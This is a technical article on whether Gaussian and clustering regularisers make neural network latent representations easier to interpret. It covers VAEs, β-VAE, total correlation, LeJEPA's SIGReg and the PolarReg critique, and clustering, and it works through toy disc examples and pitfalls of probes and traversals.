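# Interpretability of Latent Representations under Gaussian and Clustering Regularisation

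## What it means to read a learned representation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on example data. The network computes intermediate lists of numbers between its input and output. Each list is a latent representation, or embedding, of the input that produced it. For example, an inner layer may represent a photograph of a million pixel values as ten numbers, each called a latent dimension. The designer chooses the number of dimensions and what the training rewards but does not label the dimensions, and training determines what each one responds to.

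*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond watching their outputs. Much of that work begins after a network has been trained. In an older strategy, designers add a constraint during training to make the latent vectors more orderly, and expect people to find them easier to read as a result. Some constraints push the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Others tie each vector to a centroid, a learned point that represents a cluster of inputs. Whether either kind makes a representation readable depends a good deal on what "readable" means.

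### Encoders, decoders and regularisers

The autoencoder is the simplest network that shows the problem. Its encoder *f* turns an input *x* into a latent representation *z* = *f*(*x*), and its decoder *g* turns *z* back into something of the same form as the input. Training adjusts both parts to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For an autoencoder, the loss is the reconstruction error, for instance ½‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖², half the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. Since *z* usually holds far fewer numbers than *x*, the network has to compress the input and cannot just pass it through.

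Suppose each drawing in a computer-generated collection shows one grey disc on a black background. The discs differ only in size and brightness, so these are the factors of variation. We write *s* for size and *b* for brightness, both measured from the average, so a disc with *s* = 1 and *b* = −1 is large and dim. Two numbers specify any drawing, so an autoencoder with two latent dimensions can, in principle, reproduce them all.

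A regulariser is a term added to the training loss that penalises representations of an unwanted form, with a weight that sets how much the penalty counts. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent vectors, and the penalty grows as these distributions depart from a prior, the distribution that the designer wants the latent vectors to follow. The prior is commonly a Gaussian with mean zero, equal spread in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions, as Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) also describe in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*. A clustering regulariser typically penalises the distance between a latent vector and its nearest centroid. In *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) count regularising the distribution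 of latent vectors and choosing a prior with built-in structure among the main ways researchers try to give representations useful properties. They add that supervision, open or hidden, remains a key enabler.

### Decodable, disentangled, named

"The network has learned size" can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the encoder maps a disc's size *s* and brightness *b* to *z*₁ = *s* − *b* and *z*₂ = *s* + *b*. A large, dim disc becomes (2, 0) and a large, bright one (0, 2). Neither number alone gives the disc's size, but half their sum does, and half of *z*₂ − *z*₁ gives the brightness. Size is then decodable, meaning that a simple model fitted to the representation can predict it. Some way of recovering the factors must exist in any autoencoder that copies its inputs perfectly, and *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014)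 likewise infers that full reconstruction implies a latent representation which preserves every factor of variation. A weighted sum is enough to recover them in this example, but it may not be in others, because the decoder is a non-linear function and can undo much more complicated mixtures.

An encoder that computes *z*₁ = *s* and *z*₂ = *b* gives a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own latent dimension. Size can then be read off a single number, but reconstruction error is no lower for this aligned encoder than for the mixed one. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) points out that, for any invertible transformation *T*, replacing the encoder *f* by *T* ∘ *f* and the decoder *g* by *g* ∘ *T*⁻¹ leaves the error unchanged. For the discs, *T* is a turn of the axes by 45 degrees with a little stretching. In a toy experiment from the same paper, a plain autoencoder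 learned to reproduce pictures of a 2 × 2 square on a 12 × 12 grid, but did not learn the square's horizontal and vertical positions as separate features. An autoencoder did learn them separately when trained with an added objective that rewarded features an agent could change one at a time by moving the square.

Researchers do not fully agree on what disentanglement requires. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) distinguishes three properties. A representation is modular if each dimension conveys information about at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a factor's value can be determined precisely from the representation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) equates disentanglement with modularity alone. It takes explicitness to mean that a factor is easy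 to predict, for example with a linear model, which is close to decodability. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes a competing definition in which a change in one factor should change only one number. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) lets a factor spread over several dimensions and reports disagreement over whether a linear readout is necessary. The mixed encoder is explicit but neither modular nor compact, while the aligned encoder is all three. The strict definition is the useful one for someone who wants to read one factor from one number.

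Even when a representation is disentangled in the strict sense, people can label its dimensions wrongly. A named feature is a dimension, direction or cluster whose human label correctly predicts when it is active on new inputs. Suppose we replace the drawings with photographs of real discs on a chequered cloth. The discs all have the same diameter but differ in brightness, and the camera's distance varies. Suppose also that the autoencoder learns a disentangled representation, with one latent dimension for distance and the other for brightness. A person who varies the distance dimension sees the disc grow and labels the dimension "size", overlooking that the squares of the cloth grow too. The label fits every training photograph. If a disc of twice the diameter is then photographed from the same distance, the label predicts a large change in the dimension's value. But if the encoder derives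 that value from the squares of the cloth, it hardly changes, so the dimension labelled "size" is not a named feature.

It is easy to mislabel a latent dimension when working with real data. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on its Gaussian penalty, on photographs of lemons that had been graded for quality. One of the ten latent dimensions followed the zoom level of the picture. Close-ups were associated with the grade "bad quality" and distant shots with "good quality". Someone who saw only that the lemon grew larger as the dimension changed might have labelled it "size", and someone who looked only at the grades might have labelled it "quality". In a set of chest X-rays, the dimension whose values differed most between patients with and without COVID-19 tracked how close the patient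 appeared to the scanner. Labelling that dimension "disease" would have been natural but dangerous. Müller and colleagues conclude that a person has to judge what such a dimension means, because the dataset's statistics alone cannot distinguish a real sign of illness from a side effect of how hospitals took the images.

A good name may also not exist. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and allow that networks may use concepts that people have no word for.

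### Four ways of looking

In a latent traversal, the experimenter encodes one input, changes a single latent dimension in steps while holding the others fixed, decodes each version and looks at the resulting images. Steps from −3 to 3 cover nearly all the values of a dimension that follows a standard Gaussian, but *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports dimensions with a far smaller spread. It therefore sets the range from the values observed in a batch of 128 images, and some of its traversals still produced no visible change.

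A traversal can mislead readers about the encoder because it shows only what the decoder does with a latent value. Suppose a disc has size *s* and brightness *b*, the encoder computes *z*₁ = *s* and *z*₂ = *s* + *b*, and the decoder inverts this correctly. Raising *z*₂ alone makes the disc brighter and changes nothing else, so *z*₂ appears to encode only brightness. Yet a large, dim disc and a small, bright one can both have *z*₂ = 0. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) define two properties in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. A dimension is restricted to a factor if changing that dimension alone changes only that factor. It is consistent with the factor if the factor stays the same whenever the dimension does, however the other dimensions vary. They show that neither property implies the other, and count a factor as disentangled only when both hold. Here *z*₂ is restricted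 to brightness but not consistent with it. Traversing *z*₂ alone cannot reveal this; the experimenter has to vary *z*₁ as well. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) also proposes checking the decoder by decoding a latent vector, encoding the result, and comparing the two vectors. A large difference indicates a "hole" in the latent space, and images decoded from it are poor evidence about real inputs.

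Another common way to interpret a dimension is to sort a dataset by its value and inspect the highest-scoring inputs. These are real inputs, so the decoder's quirks don't affect them, but a pattern found in one dataset may not hold in others. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that scored highest on one of these numbers asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top scorers for the same number described dated historical events. Those from novels suggested a third pattern, people taking documents and devices out of bags and pockets. Each list alone would have supported a confident label. Two annotators agreed that a pattern was present for 80% of the single dimensions they examined, and for 82% of random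 directions in the space. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a particular dimension is special.

A linear probe uses a small fitted model instead of visual inspection. An investigator freezes the network, takes inputs with known values of some property *y*, and fits weights *w* and a constant *c* so that *w*·*z* + *c* predicts *y* as well as possible. For categories, a further function turns the result into probabilities. With the mixed encoder, *w* = (½, ½) and *c* = 0 recover the size of every disc. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, each measuring whether information about some factor is present there.

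Probes mislead when people treat them as evidence of more than the presence of information. They give the mixed and the aligned encoder the same perfect score, so they cannot establish disentanglement. A high score also does not show that training put the information there. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before training, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the method's correlational nature among its standing criticisms, and Barez and colleagues explain the problems this can cause. A probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the target, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and later layers of the network may never use what the probe finds.

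The usual way to read a clustered representation is to list the members of a cluster and look for what they share. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) drew a two-dimensional map of the vectors of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. They used an algorithm to find clusters in the map and a language model to label them. Many clusters matched recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. They nonetheless warn against using these clusters for anything except annotating the map.

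A list of members can suggest a group that doesn't exist. The same review points out that clustering typically forces data into discrete groups, and that people readily see clusters where there are none. If disc sizes vary smoothly, an algorithm that has to produce two groups will still return "large" and "small", even though the drawings contain no such boundary. Labellers can also find patterns in random groups. As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators read 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets, and one of them did in another 38%.

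### What the constraints are supposed to add

Researchers hope that a Gaussian constraint will yield separate axes. The usual reasoning, given in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, is that the penalty limits how much information the latent dimensions can carry. Training therefore allocates capacity first to the factors that matter most for reconstruction, and the network arrives at axes that line up with the factors. In Sangari Abiz and colleagues' example, one dimension would hold the thickness of a handwritten digit and another its rotation. For the discs, the penalty would have to favour the aligned encoder over the mixed one, although both reconstruct equally well. It is not obvious that the penalty can do this, since a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction is unchanged by a 45-degree rotation. Even where it succeeds, the axes are unlabelled,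 so the problem of the chequered cloth remains.

A cluster may be easier to name than a position along an axis, because its centroid comes with a list of members and people have many words for kinds of things. For example, four centroids could divide the drawings into large and bright, large and dim, small and bright, and small and dim. These names describe the groups well, but each combines size with brightness, and no single centroid represents size alone. Clustering could therefore produce groups that are easy to name without disentangling size from brightness.

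## How a Gaussian regulariser shapes a latent space

A Gaussian prior is symmetric, so it does not explain why a network would put size and brightness on separate axes. The loss of a variational autoencoder partly explains this, particularly through the form of the noise its encoder adds.

### The loss, step by step

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) assume that a random process generates each input *x* by drawing a latent vector *z* from the prior *p*(*z*), then drawing *x* from a distribution *p*(*x*|*z*) that the decoder computes. Training should make the observed inputs probable under this model. But the probability of an input is an average over every possible *z*, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. So a second network, the encoder, outputs an approximate distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over the latent vectors that could have produced *x*.

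The approximation leads to a quantity that a computer can estimate:

ln *p*(*x*) ≥ E[ln *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

E is the average over samples of *z* from the encoder's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln *q* − ln *p* under *q*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training raises the right-hand side, which is equivalent to lowering a loss equal to the reconstruction error plus a penalty for departing from the prior.

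For each input, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for every latent dimension. The program draws a noise value *ε* from a standard Gaussian and sets *z* = *μ* + *σε*. This keeps the randomness outside the network, so training can still compute how a small change in *μ* or *σ* would alter the loss. The decoder then reconstructs the input as *g*(*z*). If *p*(*x*|*z*) is a Gaussian of unit variance centred on *g*(*z*), the error term is ½‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖² plus a constant.

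The penalty has a simple form when the prior is the usual isotropic Gaussian with unit variance, written N(0, I), and the encoder's noise is uncorrelated too. It is then a sum over dimensions. For one dimension, the average of ln *q* is −½ ln(2π*σ*²) − ½, and the average of ln *p* is −½ ln(2π) − ½(*μ*² + *σ*²). Subtracting gives

½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²).

The penalty on a dimension with *μ* = 1 and *σ*² = 0.25 is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits.) The distance of the mean from zero accounts for 0.50 of this and the narrowness of the distribution for 0.32. At *σ*² = 0.01 the narrowness alone adds 1.81 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as *σ* approaches zero. A dimension with *μ* = 0 and *σ*² = 1 for every input has no penalty, but it also carries no information about the input.

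The grey discs show how the two terms trade off. Suppose that the decoder is linear, that size and brightness vary independently, and that differences in size contribute a variance of 16 to the pixels while differences in brightness contribute 4. If no dimension carries brightness, the decoder draws every disc at average brightness and the error term averages 2. With a dimension for brightness, the loss is lowest at a noise variance of *σ*² = 0.25. The error then falls to 0.5 at an average penalty of 0.69 nats, so adding the dimension lowers the total loss. For size, the best variance is 1/16, the error falls from 8 to 0.5, and the average penalty is 1.39 nats. The encoder therefore adds less noise to the dimensions that affect the pixels more, which are not necessarily the ones that matter more to a person.

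### β-VAE and the dimensions that go unused

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced a weight, β, on the VAE's penalty for divergence from the prior. They derived it from the problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping this divergence below a limit, where β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. They hypothesised that β > 1 would favour disentangled representations, partly because it limits the information in the latent variables and partly because the prior's dimensions are independent.

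In the linear disc example, a dimension lowers the loss only if the pixel variance it explains exceeds β. At β = 1, both size and brightness meet this condition. At β = 5, only size does, because brightness explains a variance of 4. The loss is then lowest when the encoder outputs *μ* = 0 and *σ*² = 1 on the second dimension for every drawing, and the decoder's output does not depend on that dimension. This is called posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution, the approximate posterior, matches the prior on that dimension.

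Higgins and colleagues report the same kind of loss on real images. Raising β often improved disentanglement, but it could also blur the reconstructions and remove factors that make only a small difference to the pixels. This is a concern for interpretation because such factors can be important. For example, a hairline fracture occupies few pixels of an X-ray, so a strong penalty could remove it from the representation long before it removes the patient's position.

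No single value of β suits every dataset either. In their comparisons, Higgins and colleagues use 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for faces rendered in three dimensions and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and they found that larger latent vectors needed higher values. Disentanglement got worse again when β was too high. If the latent vector cannot carry all the factors in the data, the few dimensions still in use may have to mix them. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β using a score computed from at least a few labelled factors or, if there are no labels, by looking at traversals for different values. Both methods rely on some human judgement about the factors, which is an instance of the hidden supervision that Tschannen and colleagues point to.

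An unused dimension can mislead a reader. Its means are close to zero for every input, but its sampled values follow a standard Gaussian, so a histogram of samples makes the dimension look ideal. A traversal shows no change, which could explain some of the blank traversals that *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* reports. Weak use could explain the dimensions with a small spread, since the means have a variance of only 0.1 when *σ*² is 0.9 and the cloud matches the prior. Sorting inputs by an unused dimension returns an essentially random list, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators sometimes see patterns in such lists. The penalty can help identify these dimensions. Higgins and colleagues note that uninformative dimensions have a divergence near zero, so a reader can compute each dimension's average divergence and set aside those near zero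 before trying to name what any dimension represents.

### What the penalty adds up to

Averaged over a dataset, the penalty mixes several quantities, and β raises all of them together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separated them. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset, the cloud that results from pooling the encoder's outputs for every input, and let *n* index the inputs. When the prior's dimensions are independent, the average penalty is exactly

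*I*(*z*; *n*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ ∏*q*(*z*ⱼ)) + Σ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ)).

The first term is the mutual information between the latent vector and the input, which measures how well *z* can be used to distinguish one input from another. The second is the total correlation, which measures dependence between dimensions and is zero only when they are independent. The third adds up the mismatch between each dimension's own distribution and the prior.

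In the disc example with β = 1, suppose also that size and brightness each follow a Gaussian. The aligned encoder's cloud then matches the prior, so the last two terms are zero and the whole penalty of 2.08 nats is information about the drawing. Raising β here only discards information, because the dimensions are already independent.

Chen and colleagues therefore raise only the weight on the total correlation, leave the other two at 1, and call the result β-TCVAE. *q*(*z*) is hard to estimate because it depends on every input in the dataset, while each training step uses only a small batch. A naive average over the batch tends to underestimate *q*(*z*), because each latent vector has high density under the input that produced it and almost none under the rest. Chen and colleagues instead use a weighted estimate, which is still biased but needs no extra network. An equivalent method, FactorVAE,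 estimates the same term with an auxiliary network trained alongside the model.

Whether the information term helps or hurts is less clear. Some researchers argue that latent dimensions become more interpretable when they share more information with the input, and some have dropped the penalty on this term. Others hold that restricting information produces compact, separate factors. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on information and kept the one on total correlation, performance did not change significantly, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from penalising total correlation. This is only one ablation, though, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of the information term controversial.

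An encoder can have a low total correlation and still have axes that are hard to read. If disc size and brightness are jointly Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the aligned encoder has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats, ignoring the encoder's noise. The mixed encoder, which computes *s* − *b* and *s* + *b*, has a total correlation of zero, because the sum and difference of two equally variable quantities are uncorrelated. A heavy penalty on total correlation would then favour the mixed encoder, which is harder to read. If size and brightness are independent Gaussians with equal variance, both encoders have zero total correlation and the penalty does not favour either. The penalty favours the aligned encoder when the factors are independent and not Gaussian. For instance, two independent factors that vary uniformly fill a square, and rotating the axes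 by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because an extreme value of one restricts the range of the other.

### Why the axes can line up anyway

VAEs often align their latent axes with factors of variation even without an extra penalty on total correlation. Higgins and colleagues found that the axes very commonly align with factors people find intuitive, though they write that this is not guaranteed. This preference for particular axes comes from the encoder, not from the prior.

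Kingma and Welling let the encoder output a separate variance for each latent dimension but no correlations between dimensions, so the covariance matrix of the noise is diagonal. They chose this form for convenience and present it as one option among many. According to Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, this choice together with the sampling noise makes the decoder locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes in different latent dimensions alter the output in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, selects its axes in much the same way. Rolínek et al. support their explanation with a theoretical analysis and experiments.

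The effect is easy to calculate for the discs. A change in size mostly alters pixels at the rim and a change in brightness mostly alters pixels inside it, so the two changes are close to perpendicular. With a linear decoder and the best noise level on each dimension, the part of the loss that depends on the choice of axes is

½ Σ ln(1 + *a*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ is the squared change in the pixels per unit of dimension *j*. At β = 1 the best decoder has *a* = 15 for size and *a* = 3 for brightness. The aligned encoder's cost is ½(ln 16 + ln 4), or 2.08 nats. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, each dimension changes the pixels by the average amount, *a* = 9, and the cost is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

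The difference of 0.22 nats arises because size must be encoded more precisely than brightness. The aligned encoder can put little noise on the size dimension and more on the brightness dimension. In the mixed encoder, both dimensions carry size, so both must have fairly low noise, and brightness is encoded more precisely than necessary. An encoder with correlated noise could reproduce the aligned noise pattern in the rotated axes, which would remove the aligned encoder's advantage.

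This mechanism is real, but it works only in limited cases. If size and brightness changed the pixels equally, the two encoders would have the same loss and the diagonal noise would not determine the axes. If the factors changed the pixels in overlapping ways, perpendicular directions that match neither factor would give the lowest loss. Higgins and colleagues warn that the independent components found by PCA do not in general align with the factors behind the data.

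A β-VAE trained on the researchers' own set of simple shapes put horizontal and vertical position on separate dimensions. Moving a shape sideways changes the pixels about as much as moving it up or down, so diagonal noise alone would barely favour these axes over rotated ones. But the shapes' positions filled a square grid, so the total correlation term may have favoured the grid's axes. If so, the axes were readable partly because of how the researchers generated the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves more generally that unsupervised training cannot identify the right axes without assumptions about both the model and the data.

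### Constraining the whole cloud: LeJEPA

A VAE applies its penalty to each input separately, so an encoder with no noise would have an infinite penalty even if its outputs together formed a perfect Gaussian distribution. Another family of methods constrains only the overall distribution and lets each input map to an exact point.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, do this for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of network that learns by predicting one representation from another. There is no decoder and no reconstruction. Training takes several views of an image, such as crops of different sizes, and rewards the encoder for giving them similar embeddings. With *V* views and *m* as the mean embedding of the large crops, the alignment loss for one image is

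(1/*V*) Σ ‖*z*ᵥ − *m*‖².

An encoder can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, which makes its output useless. Earlier methods avoid this collapse with training tricks, such as keeping a second, slowly updated copy of the network. LeJEPA adds a term called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), which penalises any departure of the embeddings from an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

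Comparing two distributions in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg works one direction at a time. It draws a random unit vector *a* and projects every embedding *z* in the batch onto it, which gives one number *u* = *a*·*z* per image. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this approach, because it implies that a distribution is an isotropic standard Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every direction is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian.

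Each set of projections then goes through the Epps–Pulley test, which compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a sample of *N* numbers is φ(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ exp(*itu*ₙ), an average of waves of frequency *t*. For a standard Gaussian the exact function is exp(−*t*²/2). The test statistic is

*N* ∫ |φ(*t*) − exp(−*t*²/2)|² *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where the weight *w* makes high frequencies count less. If the encoder has collapsed and every projection is zero, φ(*t*) equals 1 at every frequency, the gap is large, and the term pushes the embeddings apart. Balestriero and LeCun also considered matching moments such as the mean, variance and skewness. They rejected the idea because no finite number of moments pins down a distribution, and the higher ones make training unstable.

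The full loss is (1 − λ) times the alignment loss plus λ times the average test statistic over all directions. The recommended starting values are λ = 0.05, 1,024 directions and batches of at least 128 images. The program draws new directions at every training step, so the total number it has tried grows over time. One check used points in 512 dimensions, with two of the coordinates arranged in an X shape and the others Gaussian. The procedure found the X and unfolded it with only 16 directions per step.

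Balestriero and LeCun justify the isotropic Gaussian by its effect on probes that may be fitted later, for tasks not yet specified. They compare distributions of embeddings with the same total variance. If the variance differs between directions, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights is more biased on at least one task than it would be if the variance were equal in every direction. Without the penalty, the probe's weights vary more from one training sample to the next. For two kinds of non-linear probe, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises a measure of bias.

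These theorems concern worst-case decodability over possible tasks and do not imply that any single latent dimension is meaningful. LeJEPA's loss gives less reason than a VAE's to expect readable axes. Applying the same rotation to every embedding preserves the distances between views. It also preserves the expected regularisation term, because all directions are equally likely in SIGReg. LeJEPA lacks the diagonal noise that can make a VAE's loss favour some rotations over others.

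Balestriero and LeCun ran PCA on each image's features and displayed the first three components as red, green and blue. In the resulting pictures, colours separate a parrot or a dog from its background. This is evidence that the embedding contains the distinction between object and background, but not that a single latent dimension encodes it.

### Comparing the two kinds of constraint

VAEs and SIGReg both constrain the whole cloud of latent vectors. Gögl and Yau (2026) point out in *Var-JEPA* that a VAE's average penalty equals the mismatch between this cloud and the prior plus the information that the latent vector carries about the input. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown, the mismatch is the sum of the total correlation and the dimension-wise terms. SIGReg also targets the mismatch, although it measures it differently, but it does not penalise the information.

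Their own method rebuilds a JEPA as a variational autoencoder. One encoder handles the context, the part of the data the model predicts from, and another handles the target. Each outputs a distribution instead of a point, and decoders reconstruct the original data from the latent vectors. The predictor supplies a learned prior for the target, while the context keeps the fixed prior N(0, I). Encoders that give the same output for every input no longer achieve a low loss, because the decoders cannot reconstruct the data from that output.

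Gögl and Yau tested the parts on simulated data whose context came from one of two overlapping groups. They used a linear probe to predict each example's group from its context embedding, and measured how far the distribution of context embeddings was from N(0, I).

| Training terms | Probe accuracy | Mismatch with N(0, I) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and per-input penalties (SIGReg on target only) | 0.996 | 0.11 |
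| Per-input penalties only | 0.571 | 0.015 |
| Per-input penalties and SIGReg, no reconstruction | 0.834 | 0.015 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.995 | 10.5 |
| Reconstruction and SIGReg | 0.996 | 2.1 |

Without reconstruction, the per-input penalties produced an almost perfect Gaussian cloud, but a probe did barely better than chance. Reconstruction alone produced a cloud that was far from Gaussian, and the probe was almost perfect. The shape of the cloud therefore revealed very little here about what the embedding contained. The simulation is small and the groups are easy to separate, so it can't show that the shape never matters. It does show that a Gaussian histogram is not evidence that a representation is informative, let alone readable.

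### The dispute over isotropy

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue that LeJEPA's embeddings do not reach their isotropic target in practice, and that isotropy is the wrong target.

SIGReg is a weak test of isotropy at ordinary batch sizes. In one experiment, batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions were confined to a random 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted to minimise SIGReg. The Epps–Pulley test accepted every batch as isotropic. It accepted 90% of the batches even when the embeddings occupied only 32 dimensions. Using more random directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 was enough to detect the 48-dimensional case.

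The reason is sampling noise. When a cloud in *d* dimensions fills only *r* of them evenly, the variance of its projections differs between directions. Das and Chaudhari show that these projection variances themselves have a variance of 2(*d* − *r*)/(*r*(*d* + 2)) across directions, which is about 0.010 for *d* = 64 and *r* = 48. Even for a true Gaussian, a variance estimated from 256 samples fluctuates with a variance of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the signal is hardly larger than the noise. Using 1,024 samples reduces the noise to 0.002, but adding directions does not reduce it.

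Trained networks show the same weakness. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) for a covariance matrix Σ, which is a measure of how many directions the variance effectively occupies. An isotropic distribution in 64 dimensions scores 64. On 10,000 validation images, a network trained with SIGReg scored 22.6 after 40 passes through the training data and about 40 after 200 passes. Sampling noise does not explain the shortfall, because with 10,000 images it would lower a score of 64 by less than one.

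Their second criticism is that the target itself is wrong. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction, but the alignment loss tends to make length depend on direction. If all views of an image have embeddings of the same length *ρ*, its alignment loss is proportional to *ρ*²*D*, where *D* measures how much the views disagree in direction. Take a clear image with *D* = 1 and an ambiguous one with *D* = 4, and suppose the available lengths are 3 and 2. The sum of *ρ*²*D* is 9 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 25 if the clear image gets the longer vector, and 9 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 40 if the ambiguous one does. Training therefore tends to shorten the embeddings of ambiguous images, which lie in particular directions, between classes. Das and Chaudhari found this pattern in networks trained with SIGReg. Among photographs of black-footed ferrets, for instance, embeddings far from the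 class average in direction tended to be shorter.

Their replacement, PolarReg, treats the length and direction of representations separately. It sorts the lengths in a batch and moves them towards those an isotropic Gaussian would produce, then does the same for the angles between representations of pairs of images. It doesn't require length and direction to be independent. The clearest evidence for dropping this requirement comes from an early version of the method, tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with three runs per setting. A linear probe reached 78.9% accuracy with SIGReg, 80.0% with penalties on length, angle and dependence, and 81.0% without the dependence penalty. The final version reached 82.4%.

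On the full ImageNet-1k dataset, the larger PolarReg network reached 78.8% accuracy after 400 passes through the data, against 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. This 1.8-point gain over VISReg is Das and Chaudhari's headline result. Compared with LeJEPA itself, the larger network scored 77.2% to 75.6% after 100 passes. They also report that PolarReg matched VISReg's final accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes, using the same settings in every experiment. They report that LeJEPA's accuracy on the smaller dataset varied by up to 7.7 points depending on λ, which seems to conflict with Balestriero and LeCun's claim of stability.

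The title overstates the disagreement. Das and Chaudhari reject the independence of length and direction, but they do not want variance concentrated in a few directions. The early version of PolarReg had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64, so its embeddings were more evenly spread than those from SIGReg. Das and Chaudhari's results also do not contradict the theorems in *LeJEPA*, which concern the worst possible task, whereas ImageNet classes are natural categories with a good deal of structure.

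PolarReg's axes are as arbitrary as LeJEPA's, because rotating the space doesn't change lengths or angles. But an embedding's length doesn't depend on the axes, and people can tentatively interpret it. Das and Chaudhari treat it as a confidence score. When they kept only the 10% of ImageNet validation images with the longest embeddings, a probe's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 91.8%. Short embeddings also helped to flag galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans as unlike the training photographs. The label "clear image" is useful for long embeddings but imprecise, because length didn't detect mild blur, and a short embedding may come from a half-hidden ferret or a galaxy.

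## How learned cluster centroids shape a latent space

A Gaussian regulariser draws all latent vectors into a single cloud. Training with learned centroids pulls the vectors towards several points, so they can form groups. A reader can identify the centroid nearest to a vector without first finding the right axes, because rotating the vectors and centroids together does not change the distances between them.

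### Hard and soft assignment

The k-means algorithm looks for *K* centroids, where the user chooses *K*, that minimise the sum of squared distances between each point and its nearest centroid. It starts with a guess at the centroids, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting guesses can give different results, so people often run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest sum.

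A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as draws from *K* Gaussians, each with a weight *π*ₖ, a centroid *c*ₖ and a variance *σ*ₖ². A point *z* then belongs to each cluster with a probability

*r*ₖ = *π*ₖ N(*z*; *c*ₖ, *σ*ₖ²) / Σⱼ *π*ⱼ N(*z*; *c*ⱼ, *σ*ⱼ²),

where N(*z*; *c*, *σ*²) is the Gaussian density at *z*. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates the same two steps as k-means but uses these soft assignments as weights.

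Suppose a point at 0.4 lies between two Gaussian clusters with centroids at 0 and 1, equal weights and a variance of 0.1 each. Its squared distances from the centroids are 0.16 and 0.36, so the log ratio of the two densities is (0.36 − 0.16)/(2 × 0.1) = 1. The point belongs to the first cluster with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73. At a variance of 0.01, the log ratio is 10 and the probability is about 0.99995, so the assignment is nearly hard. With equal weights and equal variances that shrink to zero, the mixture turns into k-means.

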